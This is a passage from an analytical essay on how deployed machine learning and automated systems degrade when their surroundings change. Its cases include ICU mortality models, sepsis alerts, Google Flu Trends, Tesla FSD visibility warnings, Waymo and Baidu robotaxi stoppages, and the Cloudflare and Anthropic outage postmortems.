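In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) tested this on 21,877 intensive care stays at the hospital between 2001 and 2012. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. The public version of these records hides the real dates to protect privacy, so the researchers obtained restricted access to the years. They tested each model on a single year after training it on all the years before.

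The performance measure is AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The "raw" models received 181 measurements under their original codes. For the "grouped" models, experts had sorted the same codes into 68 clinical categories and converted each category to a common unit. The largest drop is the difference in AUROC between the first test year and the worst later year.

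| Model | Average AUROC, raw | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest drop, raw | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A random forest combines many decision trees, while LSTM and GRU-D are neural networks that process the measurements in time order. The random forest's drop of 0.29 means that, out of every 100 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked about 29 more wrongly than in its first year. Grouping the codes removed about four-fifths of that drop, but only about two-fifths of the LSTM's. When the random forest predicted which patients would stay longer than three days, its largest drop was 0.10 with raw codes and 0.03 with grouped ones.

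Yearly retraining did not solve the problem quickly because most of the training records still used the old codes, so the new columns were nearly always empty. GRU-D, which is built to handle missing values, began to recover after about two years of new records. Grouping the codes automatically by matching their descriptions to a medical vocabulary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but did not help the other two models recover.

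The standard test for such models would have hidden much of this, because it shuffles the years together before dividing the data, so the training set contains both old and new codes. With raw codes, the random forest scored 0.82 on this test but averaged 0.76 when predicting future years. With grouped codes, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

Nestor and colleagues make a strong case for grouping, but their experts had an advantage that a working hospital lacks. They knew both sets of codes when they defined the categories. In a live system, somebody would have to add 220045 to the heart rate category before the first MetaVision record reached the model, and the categories would need fresh work at every hospital that uses different software. (The experiment was also retrospective, so no doctor relied on these predictions.)

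### The sepsis model at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals use models to warn staff of it early. The University of Michigan's hospital used one from Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical records software, but switched it off in April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, because of false alarms. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the false alarms to a change in the patients, which altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

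To see how this could happen, suppose a model raises an alarm for every patient with a fever, and 20 of 100 such patients have bacterial sepsis, so one alarm in five is correct. If another 100 patients arrive with fever from the coronavirus and none of them has bacterial sepsis, the model still catches the same 20 cases, but only one alarm in ten is correct. Every temperature reading is accurate and the software works as designed, but the mix of patients has changed. The Michigan case differs in this way from the one in Boston, where the patients' hearts were beating as before and only the records had changed.

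The chair of the committee that made the decision co-wrote the letter, so the account is first-hand, but it gives no count of alarms before or after the pandemic began. There is also evidence that the model was already weak. Michigan researchers tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. That article presents the pandemic as an explanation for the study's results, which cannot be right because the data predate it. The pandemic may well have caused the extra false alarms in April 2020, but staff might have trusted a better model enough to keep using it despite them.

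### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used the number of flu-related searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. Google meant it to match official reports from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), only sooner. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that by February 2013 it was predicting more than double the CDC's share of doctor visits for flu-like illness.

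One suspected cause was Google's own search engine. Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short* explains that Google suggests related searches, so a person who looks up flu symptoms may then be prompted to look up flu vaccines. Suppose people make 200,000 flu searches a week when 2% of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, and a simple model assumes that the two rise in proportion. If new suggestions add one search for every two, the total becomes 300,000 and the model reports 3%, although nobody else has fallen ill. In *Mistaken Analysis* (2014), Lazer writes that Google assumed a constant relationship between flu searches and flu even as the search technology changed. The search engineers were changing the product to improve it for its users.

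Researchers disagree about how much of the error these changes explain. Lazer and his colleagues say only that the changes were likely to blame "at least in part". In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, they also blame the decision to leave the CDC's earlier reports and the usual seasonal pattern out of the model. Finlayson and colleagues, in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, cite the same research but don't mention the search engine. They say the errors grew worse because the system relied too much on simple seasonal trends and used too little other public data. They add that it completely missed the H1N1 flu pandemic. Search suggestions that inflate the number of searches can't explain that underestimate.

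The two accounts seem to disagree about the seasons. They could both be right if the chosen search terms rose every winter for unrelated reasons and the engineers never corrected for it. In the simple model above, suggestions could double the estimate only if every original search led to another one, which seems unlikely. But the real model was more complicated, and Google did not disclose its search terms, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation to settle the disagreement.

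The errors in Google's flu estimates followed a pattern, so an error in one week made a similar error likely in the next. Anyone who compared past estimates with the CDC's figures could have corrected much of the error without knowing its cause. CDC data that were three weeks old predicted current flu better than Google's system did, but Lazer and colleagues got the best results by combining the two and recalibrating regularly. This method works only when the true figures are available within weeks, so a hospital can't use it to check a model that predicts deaths over the next five years.

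### Recent evidence from real use

*AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, describes a comparison of seven eye-screening algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans. The share of disease they caught ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders. Because every algorithm analyzed the same images, the spread comes from the algorithms, not the clinics or patients. A hospital therefore can't assume that a product will work on its photographs just because a similar one did.

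Unusable photographs are also still a problem, and not only in low-resource settings. In a screening programme at Temple University's primary care clinics in the United States, the people taking the pictures needed continued monitoring after their initial training, according to The Hospitalist. Costa, Restrepo and colleagues, who studied portable cameras in a low-resource setting, note that pupil dilation also affects image quality and therefore the performance of AI models.

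With chatbots, the patient supplies the input, which can greatly affect accuracy. In research published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy in the laboratory, but accuracy fell below 35% when people presented the scenarios to them in conversation, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Accuracy in choosing the right action, such as calling a doctor, fell from more than 56% to about 44%. It is unclear from these numbers alone whether people left out important details, the chatbots failed to ask for them, or people misunderstood good advice.

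These studies compare products, or compare the laboratory with real use, but none follows a single model through a change in its surroundings, as Nestor and colleagues did with records from 2008. Information about such changes is also hard to collect across hospitals. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* noted that 170 hospitals and other providers were using Epic's sepsis model, but that nobody was required to report cases of poor care caused by faulty AI to a central body.

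### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

A hospital that measures a model's accuracy before and after a software change gets a single difference, which may have several causes:

$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{system}} + \Delta_{\text{patients}} + \Delta_{\text{practice}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the total change in accuracy, and the three terms are the parts due to the new software, to different patients and to changes in how staff work. The hospital knows only the total. The equation is also too simple, because the causes can interact. For example, new software often comes with new forms, which change what nurses write down.

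A change in practice can also alter the standard a hospital uses to judge a model. When the US government introduced new billing codes for sepsis, diagnoses of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, and the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell, according to the supplement by Finlayson and colleagues. It seems unlikely that severe sepsis itself had become that much more common so quickly.

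Suppose a hospital used to diagnose 50 sepsis cases a month and its model caught 40 of them. Under the new codes, doctors also record as sepsis 50 milder cases that they would previously have called something else, and the model catches 10 of those. Its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 50% because it now catches 50 of 100 cases, although the patients are no different and the model gives each of them the same score as before. If the hospital had installed new records software in the same month, it would probably have blamed the software for the drop.

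The supplement gives other examples. When US insurers and hospitals moved to a new edition of the standard diagnostic codes, the number of recorded diagnoses immediately rose or fell by more than 20% in one in six categories. In another study, the time a doctor ordered a test was more useful to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. A model that relies on this timing could go wrong if a hospital began ordering the test for every new patient.

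Some study designs can separate these causes. Researchers tested a commercial skin cancer model on the same moles before and after someone marked the surrounding skin with a surgical pen. The share of harmless moles it correctly cleared differed by up to 40%, and since the moles were the same, the ink must have been responsible. Nestor and colleagues' raw and grouped models likewise used the same patients in the same years, so a change in the patients can't explain why one random forest lost 0.29 and the other only 0.06. The change in codes accounts for roughly the difference, 0.23, although the two models' worst years may not have been the same. The remaining 0.06 could come from new patients, new practices or imperfect grouping.

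A hospital that has already made the change can compare itself with a similar hospital that did not. If accuracy fell by 0.08 at the first and by 0.05 at the second over the same period, the change might account for 0.03, provided that accuracy would otherwise have followed the same trend at both. This comparison would not have helped at Michigan in 2020, because the pandemic also reached other hospitals. Planning ahead is easier. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently in a new setting before anyone acts on its output, and monitoring its inputs and outputs after a software change. A hospital could also record the same patients in both the old and new systems for a few weeks. This would isolate the effect of the software almost completely, but the nurses would have to enter everything twice.

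## Incident files on automated vehicles

An incident file on an automated vehicle starts with a single event at a known time and place. This makes it easier to separate the trigger outside the vehicle, the system's response and the harm than it is in hospitals, which usually learn that a model has got worse from figures that change over months. Some files come from regulators, who can demand documents, and others from companies, which choose what to publish. The United States has an official record on Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility and on Waymo's robotaxis in floods. Waymo itself supplied most of the detail about the power cut that left its cars standing in the streets of San Francisco. Even less is on record about a mass stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan.

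### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a program meant to detect when the cameras no longer have a clear view and warn the driver. Regulators call this the degradation detection system. The driver is the only backup for the cameras and, without a warning, may not realise that it is time to take over.

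The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into this system in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it closed the first stage and began a more detailed one, an engineering analysis. By then it had identified nine crashes, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One person died and another was injured.

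The triggers were ordinary conditions, such as glare and airborne dust. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, limits the inquiry to conditions the car cannot clear on its own. It mostly excludes darkness and general rain, because a car has headlights and wipers.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed further crashes, and in each, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software therefore failed at the same time as the program meant to check on it, probably because both depend on the same cameras, and an image can look usable overall even when fog or dust hides a distant car.

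Tesla has since changed the system. It began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's own analysis is that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the notice that opened the second stage, NHTSA says that its concern covers the system both as Tesla first released it and as later updated. NHTSA also lists six more recent incidents that may be related, and raises the estimated number of vehicles from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million, partly by adding newer model years.

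Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw signal instead of a processed image. This could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not in pixels that glare has saturated. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the technical description and the test results.

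The July letter contains 24 requests, and several show where the regulator thinks the fault may lie. In one, the regulator asks Tesla to divide the delay before a warning into parts, including the time from when an obscured view first appears until the system recognises it, and the time from recognition until the driver gets an alert. These two parts would need different repairs, because a long first part means the software is slow to detect fog, while a long second part means it has detected the fog but some rule is delaying the warning.

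NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and whether anybody tested the effect on drivers. It asks separately about changes that reduced false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused. NHTSA does not connect the two in its letter, but false alarms would be an understandable reason to soften a warning. Suppose the cameras are badly degraded in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the program catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the clear ones. In 100,000 minutes, it would give 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Drivers would soon find a red message with a chime unbearable, but they would be less likely to notice a silent yellow one when it was correct.

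NHTSA is also interested in what drivers expect of FSD. It says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It lists 15 examples of Tesla's public messages, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. It has also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system cannot do. NHTSA does not describe the document's contents.

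Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those covering the crash-by-crash data, photon counting and the "Radar Saves Us" documents. The questions about the chime and mileage kept the August date. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash in mid-October, treats the inquiry as under way. By early December there was no news of a recall or a decision to close the case. So far, the nine crashes support a regulator's concern but not a finding of a defect.

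On 21 November Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to some early users. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims this version handles safety-critical cases 25 times better and copes more naturally with bad weather. According to the release notes, driver monitoring is less strict in the faster driving profiles. The inquiry covers all versions of FSD, but most of its evidence comes from old ones, so the nine crashes don't show how well the new warnings in version 15 work.

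### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Fortune reports that some of Waymo's driverless taxis switched on their hazard lights and stopped short of junctions, while others stopped in the middle, and human drivers had to swerve around them. One resident counted five at the lights outside his flat. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

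The cars had read the lights correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes requests confirmation of its choice from a human at the company before it moves. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog delayed the replies. Some waiting cars added to the congestion.

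Remote staff were in effect an upstream system that the cars sometimes relied on to proceed, and one outside event made many cars need them at once. A calculation that assumes independent failures leaves out this kind of correlation. A team that can handle a few doubtful junctions an hour may fall far behind when many requests arrive together.

Waymo's figure of 7,000 includes only successful crossings of dark signals. If another 70 attempts had ended with a car stuck at or in the junction, the success rate would still have been 99%, but the cars would have caused 70 obstructions in a day. Waymo does not say how many cars stalled, how many requests they sent or how long the replies took, so the 7,000 figure alone is not a measure of performance.

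Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. In his view, the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when stalled robotaxis might block roads that ambulances needed.

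Waymo's explanation, published after Koopman spoke, largely supports him. Waymo attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals, which is fair, since much of the traffic would have jammed without any robotaxis. But it also says that it devised the confirmation procedure early in its deployment, that the procedure worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adjusting it to the current size of the fleet. Waymo thus comes close to admitting that the fleet had outgrown the procedure. A large power cut in a Californian city is foreseeable, and the company could have worked out in advance how many confirmation requests one would produce.

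The two also favour different remedies. Koopman wants an earlier decision to stop. Waymo promises to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promises better emergency plans and more training for first responders. Fewer requests would shorten the queue, but each request was also a safety check. Waymo can drop most of these checks at little risk if staff nearly always confirmed the car's choice, but if they often overruled it, dropping the checks would mean fewer blocked junctions and more dangerous crossings. Waymo must have figures on how often staff overruled the cars, but it doesn't give them.

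Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who writes on automated driving, considers other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which he labels as speculation. The outage might have cut the wireless links, so that no help could reach the cars, or the cars might have rejected the help. Waymo might also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's account fits this third explanation best, since a backlog implies that the requests got through, but it does not show whether Waymo had too few staff or allocated them badly. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system handles each car separately.

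Smith's larger objection is to where the cars stopped. When an automated vehicle can't continue its trip, it should reach a stable stopped state, which engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Smith has long argued that the definition needs a minimum standard that would rule out stopping in a live traffic lane. The definition also affects where a vehicle falls on the industry's scale of automation. A level 4 vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe state without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. Smith suggests that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

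### Waymo and flooded roads

In the blackout, Waymo's cars waited when they could have gone, but on 20 April 2026 one failed to wait at a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas. The official account is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 6 May. The car was empty, and the road had a speed limit of 40 mph. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on.

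In this case the car noticed the hazard but chose the wrong response, whereas most failures in laboratory weather tests are failures to detect the hazard. Waymo describes the defect as affecting "higher speed roadways", which suggests that the speed of the road affected the decision. Stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind, so a designer might program the car to slow down when it is unsure whether water is dangerous and stop only when it is certain. The car might also have misjudged the depth. Both explanations are guesses, because the published report leaves the cause of the defect blank.

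Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the event, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, all with the defect. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it could apply the change to every car at once, without garage visits. That is an advantage over Tesla's case, where the regulator had to ask which cars had received an update.

Waymo narrowed what it calls the approved scope of operation, in effect the operational design domain, to exclude conditions with a raised risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps, without improving the cars' ability to handle water. If the company expects heavy rain in a district with low-lying fast roads, it can keep its cars off those roads for the evening, so no car has to estimate the water's depth. The recall report does not specify how much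 rain triggers a restriction or how long one lasts.

Relying on official flood alerts fails if streets flood before the alert is issued, as reportedly happened in Atlanta in May. A Waymo drove into a flooded street there after the San Antonio recall, and the company paused its service, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026). Service also stopped that month in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Flash floods can rise within minutes, while an official alert covers a wide area and depends on somebody recognising the danger. Waymo can stop service at the first sign of a storm, but it will then cancel many rides on days when the streets stay dry.

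A storm tested the restrictions again on 18 November, when downtown San Francisco received 58.7 millimetres of rain, almost as much as it normally gets in all of November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had followed the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. It stopped the service shortly after 11 a.m., by which time some of the remaining cars were stuck. Mayor Daniel Lurie counted at least five stranded on flooded streets. One passenger said that her car stopped at a flooded junction and that remote staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it to the right-hand lane.

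The cars in San Francisco mostly made the opposite mistake from the one in San Antonio, stopping in or near the water and blocking the road. Engadget describes them as unable or unwilling to drive through it. Stopping is usually safer for the passenger than trying to cross, so this may count as progress, but it is worse for an ambulance behind the car. The recall doesn't address the blockages, because it concerns faster roads and the reported blockages were at city junctions. To avoid both mistakes, a car would have to judge which water it can cross, and turn round or pull over before reaching water it can't.

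Five days later, at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service ahead of forecast storms and unusually high tides, after several days of talks with the city. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews and planned to resume gradually, but gave no date. This is close to what Koopman had recommended after the blackout. The suspension surely prevented some stalled cars, but it left the Bay Area without the service in the week of Thanksgiving and provides no evidence of how the robotaxis would have coped with the storms.

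It is uncertain whether Waymo has found a permanent repair. In May it told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy. Engadget says the company issued a software update after the recall, but the recall report describes the interim measure only as weather controls and map changes. Neither Engadget nor the Los Angeles Times mentions a final remedy in its November coverage, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because a company can file one without attracting press attention. The stranded cars are weak evidence too, since a remedy for cars that drive into deep water on fast roads would not necessarily help a car that stops at a flooded junction.

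On 17 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every state. The order did not concern flooding, but keeping the cars off the fastest roads should also make them less likely to encounter floods on fast roads. It would not have affected the 40 mph road in San Antonio. Snow may be the next condition to need its own limits. Waymo opened in Denver in September and is still testing its cars in winter conditions.

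### Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan

In March 2026 at least 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Police confirmed the stoppage. The reported cause is a network failure, but this is not an official finding.

A network failure would explain why so many cars stopped together. But a car with its own sensors and computer can physically keep driving without a connection. It stops only if its makers decided that it should, perhaps because it can no longer get remote help, or if it needs the network for something essential, such as permission to continue. So even if an outside fault triggered the stop, Baidu would have chosen how its cars respond to a lost connection.

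A failed central server, a bad software update or a corrupted map could also halt a whole fleet while the mobile network worked perfectly, and to a bystander it would look the same. Even an accurate list of stopped vehicles would not distinguish a network fault from a server fault, but the cars' logs could. If the network was at fault, the cars should have lost their connection before they stopped, and those in areas with good coverage should have kept driving. If a central server was at fault, cars all over the city should have stopped while still connected.

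Cars stopped in live lanes caused much the same harm in both cities. In San Francisco the connection evidently worked, but the remote staff were overloaded. If the reported cause in Wuhan is right, staff there could not have reached the cars at all, so the San Francisco remedy of adding staff would not have helped.

### What incident files cannot show

Suppose Tesla drivers enter dangerous fog 1,000 times. In one scenario, FSD gives a timely warning on 900 of these drives. On the other 100, the driver notices the fog unaided 91 times and crashes nine times. In a second scenario, FSD warns in time on only 100 drives. On the other 900, the driver notices the fog unaided 891 times and again crashes nine times. A regulator's file would be identical in both scenarios, with nine crashes and no timely warnings, although the warning works 90% of the time in the first and 10% in the second.

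The nine real crashes are good evidence that the warning can fail in several ordinary conditions, which may be all a regulator needs to justify an investigation. Like the bug reports on agents' tools, they do not show how often it fails, though the July letter includes a request for counts of correct, false and missed detections.

For a crash rate NHTSA would also need a distance. If $N$ is the number of crashes in the file, then

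$$N = r \times \lambda \times M$$

where $M$ is the number of miles driven in the conditions concerned, $\lambda$ is the crash rate per mile, and $r$ is the share of crashes that reach the file. For Tesla, $N$ is 9 and the other three are unknown. If every crash had reached the file, nine crashes in 10 million miles of fog and glare would be a hundred times the rate of nine in a billion. NHTSA has asked for FSD's mileage by month and by vehicle model, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would give the total distance and not the distance in poor visibility.

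The other cases lack similar figures.

| Case | What the record counts | What a rate would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla in poor visibility | 9 crashes | Miles driven with FSD in glare, fog and dust |
| Waymo in the blackout | Over 7,000 dark signals crossed | Attempts that ended in a stall or a long wait |
| Waymo in floods | 1 car in the recall report, at least 5 in San Francisco | Encounters with flooded roads that ended safely |
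| Baidu in Wuhan | At least 100 stopped cars | Cars in service at the time |

General statistics don't fill these gaps. A Los Angeles Times analysis of Waymo's safety data found that the vast majority of incidents caused no injuries, but that share could stay the same even if the number of incidents doubled. Waymo was on course for more than 14 million rides in 2025, according to Fortune. Very few of those rides can have encountered a flooded road or a dark traffic light, so Waymo could have a good overall record and still perform poorly in those conditions.

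The share $r$ is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes with FSD uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. If only half the relevant crashes became known, the true number would be 18. NHTSA (2025) had already opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla submitted late, some in a single batch. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

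NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints behind the inquiry. Information on two of the nine crashes came from Tesla, and information on the other seven came from the press or from reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order. A driver who hits a barrier in low sun may not complain because he blames the sun or does not want to tell the government that he was relying on the software. A crash also counts as relevant only if FSD was on at some point in the 15 seconds before it. This would exclude a crash in which the driver took over 20 seconds earlier, because the car was behaving strangely in fog, and then lost control.

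The number of known crashes also depends on how thoroughly someone investigates. NHTSA began with four Tesla crashes and had nine after it questioned the company, with no sign that the system had got worse. Similarly, the Waymo recall report describes one car on one flooded road, while the Los Angeles Times writes that several had driven into flooded roads in Texas. Comparing companies by the length of their incident files therefore tends to penalise the one that keeps better records. Waymo owns its cars and can read their logs the same day, whereas Tesla had trouble identifying its own crashes.

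Stalled cars are probably the least well recorded incidents. When a robotaxi stalls at a busy junction in San Francisco, it appears on social media within minutes, and the mayor counts it. The same fault may also stop a car for twenty minutes in an empty side street at 3 a.m., but nobody is hurt and nobody opens a file.

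## Engineers' own accounts of failures in connected systems

When a hundred robotaxis stop at once, only engineers with access to the logs can find out why. Some technology companies publish their engineers' findings in reports called postmortems.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's computers sit between websites and their visitors. A program called a proxy handles each page request, and a machine learning model inside it gives the request a bot score, which indicates whether a person or an automated program probably sent it. Website owners can use the score in rules that block bots. Cloudflare (2025) explains in its account of the outage that the model relies on a file that lists its features. The company rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on its network because bot operators change their methods quickly.

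To build the file, a program queries a database for the columns of a table. The database stores its data in underlying tables on many machines and has a combined table for searching them all. The query named the table but not the part of the database it belonged to, which was harmless while only the combined table was visible to the program. At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a permissions change, meant to improve security and reliability, that also made the underlying tables visible. The query then returned the same columns more than once, so the file contained duplicate features.

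The model used about 60 features and the proxy had room for 200, but the new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one at the time. The new version detected that the file was too long but had no code to handle the error, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page. The old version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, which marks a request as likely to come from a bot. Sites on the old version that used the score to block bots therefore turned away real people, while those that did not use it were unaffected.

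The same file caused a loud failure in one program and a silent failure in the other. Cloudflare doesn't explain how the old proxy produced scores of zero, but a program that starts every score at zero and skips the model when its file won't load would behave this way. The silent failure did less damage because it affected only the sites that used the score, but this was partly luck. If the old proxy had given everyone a score typical of humans, bots would have got past every blocking rule, and few site owners would have noticed quickly.

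The fault came and went because the permission change reached the database gradually. Each time the program rebuilt the file, its query ran on one of the database's machines, and the file was bad only if that machine already had the change. If half the machines had the change and the query ran on one at random, each new file would have had a 50% chance of being bad, and the network would have switched between working and failing about every ten minutes on average. Once every machine had the change, all new files were bad and the failure became constant.

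This pattern misled the engineers, since internal errors don't usually repair themselves. They suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, coincidentally went down too. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but the team needed about two hours to be confident that the feature file was the trigger. Most traffic recovered at 14:30, after they replaced the file with an earlier version, and the last services did at 17:06.

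The outage also weakened a second classifier, Cloudflare's email filter. The filter temporarily lost access to data on the reputation of internet addresses, so it detected spam less accurately and failed to flag some newly registered domains. Email kept arriving as usual, and the company says there was no critical effect on customers. A user who found a few extra junk messages would have had no reason to connect them with a database permission.

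Cloudflare published its account the same day, and some details are inconsistent. It gives the start of the outage as 11:20 in one place and 11:28 in another. Cloudflare also wrote that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, well below the limit. Either the number of rows more than tripled, or the file normally listed more features than the model used. Neither problem casts much doubt on the main explanation, because the network recovered when the engineers restored the old file.

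The permission change was an external fault for the people who maintain the bot model, but like the change of unit at the bank, it came from colleagues. The maintainers could have asked those colleagues for notice, which website owners could not do. Cloudflare plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks user input, which suggests that it had trusted the feature file because it produced the file itself.

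### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Cloudflare's outage lasted less than six hours, but Anthropic's Claude gave some users worse answers for weeks in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem entirely to faults in the systems that run the model.

The first fault was a routing error. From 5 August, some ordinary requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers the company was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens, and received worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

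Misrouting a small share of requests can affect a large share of users, because each person sends many. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server at random, a person who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of at least one bad answer. If 16% do, a person who sends only two has about the same chance. The real errors were clustered, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports contradicted each other.

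On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong setting on its TPUs, a type of chip designed by Google. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Users who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps of the calculation kept more digits than others, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding the compiler fault. A fast method of finding the most probable tokens then sometimes returned completely wrong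 ones, but only for certain batch sizes and models. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed these failures. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the finished program may not register a wrong token along the way. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company also admits it relied too much on noisy evaluations. If 0.8% of requests in a 500-task benchmark had gone to the wrong server, four tasks would have been affected, and the score would have fallen by less than a point even if all four had failed. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's score on such a benchmark varies by more than that between runs. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously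 on its production systems, because a test sent straight to the right server cannot detect a routing error.

All three causes were external to companies that had built products on Claude, but the routing error and the wrong setting were Anthropic's own mistakes. The compiler fault came from outside Anthropic, and it reached users because Anthropic's engineers had removed the workaround. Only the routing error affected customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and it never reached more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service or 0.0004% on Google's.

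Many users had suspected that Anthropic was deliberately lowering quality to save money at busy times. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. That may well be its policy, but a change in how it balanced load did make answers worse for many people, so users who saw a connection with load were partly right.

### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* to explain another decline. It again describes three overlapping changes, this time in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who sent requests directly to the model's programming interface.

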